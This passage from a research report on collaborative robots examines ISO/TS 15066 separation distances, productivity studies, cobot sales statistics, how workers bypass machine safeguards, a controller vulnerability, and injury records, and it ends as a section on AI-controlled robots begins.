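Speed and separation monitoring frees the arm from the force limits, but the cell needs enough clear space around it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop in time:

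S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm brakes. S_r is how far the arm travels before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a UR5, a small cobot, moving at 0.3 metres per second. The system takes 0.08 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.15 seconds to stop. The intrusion distance is 0.08 metres, and each position error is 0.02 metres. The table below uses these values and assumes a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. Its last column raises the arm's speed to 1 metre per second and assumes the same rate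 of braking, so stopping takes half a second.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 0.3 m/s (m) | Arm at 1 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, 1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time) | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Intrusion before detection | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Position errors | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.53 | 1.38 |

Along a bench two metres wide, the strip that has to stay clear grows from about 1.1 to 2.8 square metres. About two thirds of the distance comes from the person's assumed walking speed. The UR5 calculation used only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, which would shorten the first distance to 0.35 metres. But unless sensors track the person's speed, the specification sets it at 1.6 metres per second, or 2 metres per second when the person is within half a metre.

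Larger separation distances can reach into the aisle. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a distance of 2.92 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, which is probably an underestimate because they allow only 7 centimetres for braking from that speed. In a small factory, the monitored area often overlaps with walkways, so driverless delivery vehicles also stop the arm. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles, and leaving out the allowance for walking speed when a vehicle approaches. That would save floor space, but a person mistaken for a vehicle would lose most of their protection. The wider-angled of their two cameras could not reliably distinguish a person from the background beyond two metres.

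### Output in two working cells

A larger protective field lets the arm move faster, but more people walk into it by accident and stop the arm. In the example above, shortening the field by 0.31 metres lowers the permitted speed from 1 to about 0.77 metres per second.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tested a way of finding the best compromise in two production cells at two companies. Over several shifts, a depth camera recorded where people stood and walked, and software sorted those working at the cell from those passing by. The researchers then replayed the recorded movements against each possible field and counted the stops it would have caused. They chose the field with the lowest value of

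c_s × stop rate + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom)

where v is the speed that the field permits and v_nom is the arm's normal speed. The weights c_s and c_p are the cycle time lost to a stop and to running below normal speed.

In one cell, the method cut the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells. A gain of this size is plausible because people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the original field. The underlying data are private under non-disclosure agreements, and the researchers describe results from two cells as indicative.

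This gain is smaller than laboratory work suggests. Bajrami and colleagues cite an earlier method that resized the safety zone continuously as the arm moved, which cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. That method assumed near-perfect information about the person's position, so companies adjusting an existing cell should expect gains closer to 9%.

Some productivity claims for cobots compare working with robots to all-human work. Zanella and colleagues, for example, write that working with robots can cut cycle times by up to 50%, citing a doctoral thesis from 2011, five years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. The comparison may show why a factory would want a cobot, but it doesn't show how much faster the cobot would be without the limits.

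### Cells that switch between the two methods

A cell can combine the two methods by running the arm fast while people are far away and slowing it to a force-limited speed when they come close. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, timed a KUKA iiwa tightening three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. From force and pressure measurements, they set speed limits ranging from 0.05 metres per second near the head to 0.2 near the thighs. They ran each method ten times:

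| Method | Cycle time (s) | Cycles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 m/s | 35.1 | 103 |
| Laser scanner, 1.6 m/s slowing to 0.05 m/s | 27.0 | 133 |
| Camera that recognises body parts | 22.8 | 158 |

The arm's top speed with the scanner was 32 times the constant speed, but output rose by only about 30%. Some parts of each cycle, such as tightening a screw, probably take the same time however fast the arm travels, and the arm also had to slow down whenever the person was close. A large cut in speed can therefore reduce output by much less, especially where the arm spends little time travelling.

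The camera added about another 18% to hourly output, even though its software took up to 0.81 seconds to respond, during which a person can walk 1.3 metres. The true gain may be smaller, because Bricher and Müller left the arm's braking distance out of the separation distance. They reasoned that the arm slows down and doesn't stop, but slowing from 1.6 to 0.05 metres per second is nearly a full stop. They tested one person on one task and say that the system is not certified or ready for use.

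Thumm and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. They recorded the movements of six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its path the robot would have completed under each method, compared with a robot that ignored the people. These are the results for robots with sharp tools:

| Method | Share of unrestricted path completed |
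|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Constant 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Track the person and stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% |
| Full speed, slowing to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Track the person, slow for possible contact, always assume clamping | 82.3% |
| Track the person, slow for possible contact, recognise when clamping is impossible | 92.5% |

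The stop zone did so badly because the tasks kept people close to the robot almost all the time. It would do much better in a cell that a worker enters only twice an hour. The last row shows that a robot with detailed knowledge of the situation can respect contact limits and still do nearly all its work. In a test on a real robot, the best method completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for a method that stopped the robot at the last moment.

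The benefit of recognising clamping is less certain. A gain makes sense for sharp tools, because skin tolerates a much harder blow when the body part can move. But Thumm and colleagues report almost the same gain for blunt tools, even though they list identical energy limits for clamped and free contact with blunt surfaces. Something else in the simulation must explain at least the gain for blunt tools.

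Their baseline speed of 0.25 metres per second is also imperfect, since they argue it can be unsafe for heavy robots and sharp tools. The methods that use it may therefore be both slower and less safe than the tracked methods, but these depended on a laboratory motion-capture system that few factories would install.

Any method that reacts to people also makes output harder to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of randomness in cycle time estimates. A planner matching the cell to the rest of a production line may prefer a slower arm with a steady cycle. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the cycle time varied by 0.04 seconds at constant speed, compared with 0.59 seconds with the laser scanner.

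### Are the limits too strict?

In a study cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% of German integrators said safety standards limit what cobots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Fraunhofer IPA found that safety compliance accounts for about 20% of the engineering cost of a robot application. Experts it interviewed wanted safety work to focus more on what people are likely to do and less on theoretical scenarios.

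The calculations for the Franka arm suggest that its speed often depends more on which contacts are possible than on the force limits themselves. Under the half-mass rule, with no information about the contact, the arm may move at 0.10 metres per second. If the builder keeps it away from people's heads, the most restrictive case is a hand pinned to the bench, and the standard's values allow 0.22 metres per second. If the builder also removes every surface on which the arm could trap someone, the chest becomes the most restrictive part of the upper body, and the limit rises to 0.81. That is eight times the original speed, with the same force limits and no new sensors. In many cells, the builder can't remove every such surface, because the arm has to put parts down somewhere, but can often confine the slow speed to the last few centimetres above the bench.

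The complaint about lost speed and output is weaker when it is about the force limits themselves. The Magdeburg measurements suggest that the limits for the trunk should be lower, which would slow the arm further. Basing the limits on a higher level of harm than pain would let arms move faster, but that is a decision about how much workers should have to endure, and there is still little data on injury.

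The strongest reason for a fixed, cautious limit is that the builder doesn't know who will walk into the cell. It might be a cleaner, a visitor or a worker bending down to pick up a dropped screw. If a system that raises the speed after recognising a chest mistakes a face for one and lets the Franka arm move at 1.55 metres per second, the model predicts about seven times the force permitted for the face. In Bricher and Müller's tests, one recognition method failed to detect people at all in certain poses. Any sensor that permits a higher speed has to work as reliably as the speed limit it replaces, and nobody has yet shown that ordinary cameras and neural networks can do that.

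It is reasonable to place a protective field according to how people are likely to behave, as long as the field still stops the arm when someone does something unlikely. Likely behaviour is a poor basis for deciding how hard the arm may hit, because people sometimes do things nobody expected, as Kenji Urada presumably did when he climbed over the fence.

Bajrami and colleagues' method maintains this distinction. Their camera has no connection to the robot's controls, and a safety engineer reviews the proposed field before anyone adopts it. A camera error can lead to a poor proposal, but the laser scanner still stops the arm. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell without these safeguards.

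Even so, the researchers found no other companies willing to try the system. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the study of German integrators, only 32% thought it worthwhile to use safety data to reassess a cell already in operation. A cautious speed chosen when a cell is built will therefore probably stay for years, even if later measurements would justify a faster one. Bajrami and colleagues recommend choosing the field at the planning stage, before there is an approved assessment to reopen.

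## How widely are collaborative robots used, and do they work beside people?

The contact limits protect people and slow the arm only where someone can come within its reach. Industry statistics show roughly how many cobots factories buy, but there is much less evidence on how many of them work without a fence, and even less on how many share a task with a person.

### How many cobots factories buy

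The most widely quoted count comes from *Collaborative Robots*, an infographic by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which gives 57,040 new cobots for 2023, or 10.5% of all industrial robots installed that year. IFR estimated the 2017 share at 4%, or about 15,000 of 381,000 robots. Cobot installations nearly quadrupled in those six years, while installations of all industrial robots grew by 42%.

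Probably about 64,000 cobots were installed in 2024. A slide in IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025) marks cobot installations with "+12%", though it is unclear whether this is one year's growth or an average. If it is one year's growth, installations rose from the 2023 figure to about 63,900, which is 11.8% of the 542,076 robots that Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, reports for 2024. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a trade summary that cites IFR, gives a share of nearly 12%.

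IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 total robot installations in 2025 but gives no separate figure for cobots. IFR covers cobots in its full report, which costs 1,550 euros.

Cobots have a larger share in North America. Companies there ordered 7,212 of them in 2025, or 19.6% of all robots ordered, according to figures from the industry group A3 in RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026). They accounted for only 10.7% of the money spent, because the average cobot cost about $33,000, compared with about $68,000 for other robots.

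Cobots' usual share of robot orders is closer to one in six than to the "nearly 20%" in the headline, which was raised by one strong quarter. A3 reported that cobots made up 16.1% of orders in the first nine months of the year and 28.6% in the last three. The share was back down to 15.4% in the first half of 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026).

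A3's orders are also hard to compare with IFR's installations. IFR counts roughly 47,500 robots installed in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2025, while A3 counts 36,766 ordered. A3's figures probably leave out some suppliers, and nobody outside those companies knows how many of the missing robots are cobots.

### Why the counts do not line up

A third count comes from Interact Analysis, a market research firm. Its release *Collaborative robots shipments will more than double by 2030* (2026) reports nearly 58,000 cobots shipped worldwide in 2025, while Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30* (2026) gives the firm's figure as about 57,000. Compared with IFR's 57,040 for 2023, either number could give the impression that the market didn't grow in two years.

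The two series start from different counts for 2024. Interact Analysis says shipments grew by 14.5% in 2025, so its 2024 count must have been about 50,000. IFR's was probably about 14,000 higher.

IFR gathers reports from robot suppliers and national robotics associations, and counts only robots for industrial settings. Interact Analysis interviewed more than 30 companies in manufacturing, logistics and services. Its wider scope should produce a higher total, but its total is lower, so the two organisations probably also disagree about which arms are cobots or which suppliers to include. Growth rates are meaningful only when calculated from one organisation's figures.

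### What a sale does and does not establish

Cobot sales figures count arms designed for collaborative use, whether or not people work beside them. A factory may put such an arm behind a fence, and IFR's infographic includes cobots used this way. Another factory may leave out the fence but give nobody a reason to approach the arm. A conventional robot with laser scanners can also work without a fence, but cobot statistics don't count it.

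IFR's infographic sets out five levels of closeness between people and robots. The right-hand column applies them to the gearbox bench.

| IFR's level | What the person and the robot share | At the gearbox bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | Nothing | The arm drives screws behind a fence |
| Coexistence | No fence between them, but separate workspaces | The worker packs finished gearboxes at the next table |
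| Sequential collaboration | A workspace, in turns | The worker seats a housing and steps back, then the arm drives the screws |
| Cooperation | A task, at the same time | The worker straightens the cover while the arm is screwing it down |
| Responsive collaboration | A task, with the arm adapting to the person | The arm moves to another screw when the worker's hand is in the way |

Power and force limiting matters most in the last two rows. In the second row, contact happens only if someone strays, and in the third, monitored standstill is often enough.

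According to IFR, most collaborative applications today are in the second and third rows. OSHwiki also concludes from IFR's work that a large share of cobots are not engaged in true collaboration. IFR represents the companies that sell these robots, and they would gain from a picture of people and robots working hand in hand, so its judgement is more credible than the opposite claim would be. It is still a judgement, though, and IFR gives no percentage.

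An older Fraunhofer study of 25 German manufacturers found a similar result. Coexistence was the most common arrangement, and genuine collaboration was almost absent. Twenty-five companies in one country are too few for a worldwide estimate, and the study predates much of the growth in sales.

Such findings are harder to combine because sources define the same terms differently. IFR uses "coexistence" for people and robots in separate workspaces without a fence, while OSHwiki uses it for those that share a workspace but not a task. OSHwiki's "cooperation" includes a robot that prepares parts for an assembly worker, which IFR would probably place one level lower. Two surveys could therefore report the same share of "cooperation" but count different kinds of work.

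In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots in their workplace, according to OSHwiki. A car plant with a single cobot could have thousands of employees who truthfully answer yes. The share of industrial workers who regularly come within reach of a cobot must therefore be lower than 10%, assuming respondents knew which machines counted, but the survey doesn't show how much lower.

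### What European robot professionals told Fraunhofer IPA

Fraunhofer IPA surveyed 203 European professionals and conducted 20 in-depth interviews with end users, integrators and robot makers. The survey asked how likely the respondent's facility was to invest in fenceless robotics within the next two years. A combined 71% chose "every project", "multiple projects" or "pilot testing or limited number of projects". The report's summary states that these participants are already deploying stationary cobots, but the figure measures intentions, probably mixed with some current use.

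Safety was the leading concern among the study's respondents for every type of robot, ahead of justifying the investment and reaching the desired cycle time. Of those with risk assessment experience, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for reducing the risks of unfenced robots, citing its cost, its limited awareness of what is happening around the robot, and difficulties with parts and tools.

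The estimate that safety takes up about a fifth of the engineering work comes from the expert interviews, not the survey. The experts said the share can exceed 20% for unfenced applications in large companies, mostly because of risk assessment and the measures that follow from it. The study appears to put the share at 15% for small and medium-sized companies.

Respondents also described what makes risk assessment difficult:

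- 72% pointed to gaps in data and tools, a category that includes trouble keeping up with safety standards.
- 66% pointed to problems of process and integration, such as balancing safety against performance.
- 60% pointed to a shortage of experts and the cost of hiring them.

Only 50 people answered this question. Even if they had been a random sample, each percentage would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the order of the three means little.

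Respondents most wanted a tool that accurately estimates force and pressure while they are still designing the application (83%). Integrators normally learn these values only once the cell exists, when changes are expensive. In addition, 81% wanted software that configures the safety measures automatically, and 79% wanted guidance through the risk assessment. Of 110 respondents, 55% believed that smart tools could halve the effort of risk assessment, though most of them have presumably not used such tools.

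These answers support only limited conclusions. Although the survey had 203 respondents, only about 50 to 165 answered each question. The industry is known for only 128 respondents, of whom 11 were system integrators, the people who usually carry out the assessment. More than half (55%) worked for companies with over 1,000 employees, whereas cobot makers direct much of their marketing at small firms. An AI research centre funded the study, which may partly explain why so many of the questions concern smart tools.

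### Why buyers keep their distance

Trade sources say some companies buy cobots because they are easy to set up, even if nobody will work with them. IFR acknowledges that many cobots work where direct interaction is not required and a conventional robot could do the job. It says buyers are attracted because a worker can teach some cobots by moving the arm by hand or using a tablet, which suits companies that lack automation engineers or make small batches. Robotics 24/7 likewise lists ease of use, lower cost and improved safety among the reasons for growth in 2025.

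New products suggest the same thing. Samantha Mou, an analyst at Interact Analysis, describes a wave of "industrial cobots", including a model from the Chinese maker JAKA that carries 40 kilograms. These arms lift more than earlier cobots but control force less precisely, and their makers intend them for jobs that conventional robots used to do. Buyers who planned to have people's hands next to the arm would be unlikely to give up precise force control for a higher payload.

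This explanation comes from sellers and analysts, and none of these sources asked a sample of buyers why they chose a cobot. Doing without a fence can also be part of the convenience, because it saves floor space and lets the arm fit into an existing line even when nobody works with it. But IFR's claim that cobots most often need no additional safety measures on the factory floor goes too far, because IFR also states in its infographic that a risk assessment of the intended application is obligatory.

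Dangerous tools and workpieces rule out shared work in some jobs. Welding grew fastest in 2025 among the applications that Interact Analysis tracked, and limiting a robot's force does not make a welding arc safe to reach into. But material handling and assembly together brought in nearly half of cobot revenue, and many of those jobs involve blunt parts and padded grippers, so dangerous tools cannot explain the whole pattern.

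The Fraunhofer IPA study makes the cost of assessment the best documented of the obstacles, but its effect on the choice of layout is an inference. An unfenced cell needs a risk assessment whether or not anyone shares the task with the robot. A company that allows contact must also pay for force and pressure tests, most of which it could avoid by having the arm stop whenever a person steps in. This very likely influenced some decisions, but no respondent was asked whether it had.

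Some owners may keep people away from their cobots so that the arms can run faster, because the contact limits can reduce an arm's permitted speed several-fold. Of the possible explanations, this one has the best measurements but the least evidence about owners' motives. Cobots are slow for industrial robots even with nobody nearby, and a buyer who cared most about speed would have bought a conventional arm. Concern about speed probably better explains why about nine in ten new robots are still conventional than why cobot owners keep people away.

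These explanations can all be true of different cells, or of the same one. A small firm may buy a cobot because its staff can program it, then fit it with a welding torch and never consider having people work beside it. To find out how common each explanation is, someone would have to visit a representative sample of installed cells, record who comes within reach of the arm and how often, and ask the owners why they use the cells that way.

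Without such a survey, nobody can use the number of cobots sold to calculate how dangerous shared work is. Suppose that 100,000 cobots injure 20 people in a year. That is one injury for every 5,000 cobots working near people if people work within reach of all of them, but one for every 500 if people work within reach of only a tenth and all the injuries happen there.

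## How are the limits broken or bypassed, and what injuries follow?

A cobot's limits protect people only while they suit the tool, the task and whoever is in the cell. They can fail because nobody assessed the cell, someone later changed the tool or program, someone loosened a setting or removed a guard, or an intruder interfered with the controller. Researchers have described examples of most of these failures on cobots, but the examples are mostly anecdotes and hardly any include an injury.

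### Cells that nobody assessed

Some buyers believe that a cobot is safe whatever it does. An executive considering buying cobots told researchers "you don't have to worry about the risks with cobots" during a study for the government of New South Wales, Australia (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2022, *Working safely with collaborative robots*). Some users in the study assumed that the arm had a kind of common sense that would stop it from hurting anyone.

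The researchers attribute part of the confusion to how suppliers sell the arms. A supplier vouches only for the arm and its controls, not for the tool or the task. Buyers don't have to hire an integrator to assess the tool and task, and users often did not know where the supplier's assurance ended.

The study's researchers found 1,018 academic papers, read the 114 most cited closely, and added 24 reports and standards from outside academic publishing. They then interviewed 15 people, including suppliers, integrators, researchers and cobot users. They found causes of harm such as component faults and cyberattacks in the literature, but bypassed safety measures, improvised tools and overconfidence in the robot came up only in the interviews. The most cited research on cobot safety therefore seems to include little about how people get around the limits.

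Nobody in the study counted unassessed cells, and the sample is too small and selective to support an estimate. Nine of the 15 participants came through recommendations, and the group leaned towards cobot enthusiasts. Many were afraid of incriminating themselves or their employers, so the researchers asked them about problems they had seen elsewhere in the industry. Pandemic restrictions also prevented the planned site visits. These limitations probably hid some failures, although suppliers and integrators also have a reason to blame their customers.

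### Changes after the assessment

One user told the researchers about attaching a drill to a cobot with plastic zip ties, and realising afterwards that there would have been no way to switch the drill off immediately. Stopping the arm does not stop a tool that has its own power supply. Other users had fitted hot wires and grinding tools, often without a risk assessment. A supplier had seen customers buy air-powered grippers made for conventional robots because tools designed for cobots cost more. Limiting the arm's force does not limit how hard such a gripper closes on a finger.

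Many users relied on simulation software to check new tasks, but the software treated the tool as a static object and ignored flying debris. One interviewee described a better procedure, which starts with a simulation and then tests the arm alone, with the tool switched off, with the tool running, with real material, and finally with a person beside it. Only one interviewee reported testing programs before people worked alongside the arm.

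A cell can also change without anyone on site intending it. One user said that a manufacturer's software update reset the arm's calibration points without warning, which made the arm move unexpectedly. In another incident, a cobot took a path its user had not foreseen and punched through a Perspex screen. This was the clearest physical accident in the study, and it injured no one.

### Loosened settings

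Amin and colleagues report that people override speed and other safety limits to raise output. The limits can reduce an arm's speed several-fold. Users who move a cobot around also switch off its sensors, or have to reconfigure them, at each setup. The study gives no example of a resulting injury, and nobody appears to have counted how often users loosen a cobot's limits.

A raised limit is also harder to notice than a missing fence. If someone on the night shift doubles the permitted speed at the gearbox bench, the worker who arrives in the morning sees the same arm in the same place. Evidence on how often people bypass protection therefore has to come from machines with visible guards.

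### Bypassed guards on other machines

German accident insurers have twice studied the bypassing of protective devices on machinery. HVBG, then the insurers' federation, examined it in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), after the insurers' accident investigations suggested that workers often disabled these devices deliberately. Around 1,000 safety experts estimated that protective devices were bypassed, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV. People did this to simplify or speed up their work, among other reasons.

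The insurers' research institute, IFA, ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, puts the average estimate of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%. On 17.2%, people defeated the safeguard for a particular task and then restored it. On the other 10%, they left it defeated, which also endangers people who don't know about it.

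The overall figure fell from 37% to 27%, but there may have been no improvement in the industries most like those of the first study. DGUV describes the 2006 study as one of metalworking machines, and in the later survey respondents from the wood and metal industries estimated 39.6%. Among all respondents, 57% believed that the problem had declined over the previous decade.

Both surveys rely on estimates, which varied widely in the second. Its organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the subject. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from manipulated protective devices to the survey. None of the 16 survey questions asked for a number of injuries, so that estimate must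 have another basis. In the survey, 25.7% of respondents said they knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard in a company where they worked or which they supervised.

### Undisciplined users or obstructive guards?

Workers may bypass guards because they are careless and managers tolerate it, or because the guards make necessary work harder than it has to be.

The tasks support the second explanation. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63%), followed by setting up and adjusting (52%) and repair (51%). In all of these, someone has to watch the machine move, often from close by. If the manufacturer provides no safe mode for this, the worker can bypass the guard or leave the job undone.

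About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said the same of protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which generally hinder work less. Ignorance is also unlikely to explain why machine manufacturers' own staff defeat safeguards during installation or servicing, which 21% of respondents had seen. Some machines arrived with the means of defeating the guard.

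The next table suggests that discipline still matters. It compares answers from respondents who said a manager had known about a defeated safeguard with answers from those who said no manager had.

| | A manager knew | No manager knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with temporarily defeated safeguards | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident as a result | 36.8% | 17.9% |

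Permanent defeating was almost twice as common where a manager knew about it, but temporary defeating was only about 30% more common. This fits the idea that people defeat a guard because it obstructs a task, and leave it defeated because nobody makes them restore it. Nearly two thirds of cases were temporary, so obstruction probably accounts for more of the problem than weak discipline does.

DGUV treats a manager's knowledge as tolerance, which is only partly justified. The right-hand column also includes managers who knew nothing about the problem, and managers are more likely to notice defeated guards when many guards are defeated. The comparison therefore can't show how much managers would achieve by being stricter.

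Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1% in large companies. DGUV states that all the respondents who found defeating acceptable, 18.6% of the total, came from these small firms, but that cannot be right because only 14% of respondents worked in or for firms of that size.

Respondents wanted remedies of both kinds. The most popular was intelligent safeguards (72%), such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, followed by a clear commitment from management (67%). EU law already makes designers partly responsible. Under the requirements that IBF Solutions quotes, guards must not be easy to bypass and must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. Where possible, people should be able to change tools and do maintenance without removing the guards.

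### How far the pattern carries over to cobots

DGUV's survey does not report robots separately, so applying it to cobots is an inference. A force-limited cell may have no door to bypass. A worker can stand beside the arm, watch it move and free a jammed part, which removes the most common reason for bypassing a guard. Scanners, which some cells use, are in the category of safeguards that people bypass least.

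A cobot's slowness, however, affects every cycle, not just the occasional repair. A supervisor who raises a speed limit to meet a production target has no reason to lower it the next day. Cobots may therefore have fewer temporary bypasses than other machines, but a larger share of their bypasses may be permanent. The German survey also found that safeguards were defeated most often in small firms, which are a main target of cobot marketing.

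*Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (Guertler, Amin and colleagues, 2022), the second report from the New South Wales project, addresses both explanations. Two of its five design principles are to prevent and detect tampering, and to make the cobot and its safety features easy to use. The German figures suggest that ease of use deserves at least as much effort as preventing and detecting tampering. Locking the settings makes them harder to bypass but doesn't remove people's reason for doing so.

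### Tampering with the controller

An integrator told Amin and colleagues that it was relatively common to hear of operators sabotaging cobots because they feared for their jobs, in some cases by altering programs so that the arm crashed into equipment. Another interviewee had heard of operators damaging the arm with harsh cleaning. These accounts are second-hand, and none includes an injury to a person.

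The evidence on outside attacks is limited to a serious software flaw with no known victims. In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed that someone on the same network as one of the company's arms could take over its controller without logging in, if a certain remote interface was switched on. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The company released a fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it.

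Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that control of a single cobot "may pose hazards to humans". She adds that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so an intruder who gets in may reach many machines. Neither she nor the company's advisory addresses whether an intruder could change the safety limits. If the limits held, the intruder could still move the arm when the worker expects it to be still, but the contact would stay within the force and speed that the builder had allowed. A low speed set only in the task program would not give this protection.

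Regulators and manufacturers had already begun to respond. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, and the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it. In October 2026, Techman Robot (2026) announced that it had been certified to security level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2, a standard for industrial control components, after an audit by the testing company DEKRA. That level is meant to stop deliberate intruders with simple means, not well-equipped ones. A month later, Mattalian (2026) reported that Universal Robots was building security features into its newest arms and software.

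Arms already in factories depend on their owners to install the fixes. Interviewees in New South Wales said that users usually avoided software updates unless the arm needed one to keep working, because updates often reset its calibration. According to *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, production staff see the robot as equipment, the IT department sees network traffic, and safety staff see hazards, so it may be unclear who should install the fix. Product specialists at KEBA expect that small and medium-sized robot makers will be unable to maintain security on their own and will have to buy it from larger suppliers.

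### What the injury records show

Official records show that robots injure people, but not how often cobots do. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the severe injury reports that US employers send to the federal workplace regulator and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures.

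The study's summary does not give the share of injuries that involved cobots. Severe injury reports would also miss most of the harm a cobot does within its limits, because a bruise is not a severe injury. The reports are more useful for finding cases where a limit was missing, wrong or irrelevant to the hazard.

A larger set of records covers milder injuries. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state's compensation claims for words such as "robot" and "cobot". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results and kept 1,076. About 85% of these claims involved no more than a week off work. The abstract states that 75.7% involved "working with robotic arms for collaborative applications". Readers could easily take this to mean that cobots caused three quarters of the injuries.

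The study does not support that reading, because the share of claims that involved cobots is unknown. The reviewers coded a claim as collaborative if the person was working with a robot on a task such as assembly, material handling, inspection or welding. Welders were the largest occupational group, and the records begin 15 years before ISO published its first specification for collaborative work. The reviewers could confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims, so in at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims the robot was caged or they could not determine its surroundings.

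Many of the Ohio injuries would have happened whatever the robot's force limit. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounted for 20.6% of claims, and falls, slips and trips for 10.6%. In 18.8% of claims, the robot had no power. Temporary agency workers placed in manufacturing made 98 of the claims, about one in eleven. These workers may not know the workplace or the robot, so a limit that works without training matters most for them.

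Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards may have helped. Claim counts alone cannot show this, because the number of people working near robots could have changed and many plants closed for weeks during the pandemic in 2020. The researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the employers. The state fund's data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and injuries for which workers never filed a claim.

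Calculating an injury rate for cobots requires the number of people they injured and the number of hours people spent within reach of them. Injury records rarely identify the type of robot, and nobody collects the hours. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would easily supply the first figure. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, recommends a standard way of classifying robot injuries. Neither change would show how many hours people spend within reach of cobots.

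Cobots have probably injured some people. When New South Wales published safety guidelines in 2023, the head of its workplace regulator referred to "several cases of workers being injured in cobot-related incidents" overseas, according to Food Processing's *NSW Government releases first robot safety guidelines* (2023). The article gives no details of those cases. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that cobots are safe, because such cases would be hard to identify from the records even if there were many.

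### Harms that force limits do not address

Amin and colleagues also asked about stress, fatigue and the effect of cobots on people's jobs. Fear of losing work was the main source of stress. Salespeople said that cobots took over only dirty, dangerous and repetitive jobs, but one operator found programming a cobot repetitive and tedious. Even experienced users became nervous beside an arm carrying a heavy load or moving fast, which can happen even when the arm stays within every contact limit.

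Interviewees rarely spoke about psychological harm, even when the researchers asked repeatedly. A manager of cobot operators suggested that people in male-dominated workshops fear looking weak, and another said that operators hid their fatigue because they thought it would count against them. Shared work lasted from 30 minutes or less to several hours, and the researchers found no standard that set a maximum. Interviewees also worried that companies could collect and sell data from the robots' sensors without workers' consent.

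Control over the work was another concern. In some factories, senior staff wrote the programs, and operators only switched the arm on and off. Operators who could adapt the program to their own way of working liked doing so. Because the limits run separately from the task program, a factory can lock them and still let operators choose the order in which the arm drives the screws.

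## Do the limits hold when a learned AI model controls the robot?

The force tests start from a list of places where the arm might touch someone. An integrator can write that list because the arm repeats a stored program. Some newer robots instead use a neural network to choose each movement from sensor readings, camera images and sometimes a written instruction. Researchers call a network that turns images and instructions into movements a vision-language-action model. Other networks learn by reinforcement learning, trying out movements and gradually favouring those that earn a high score.

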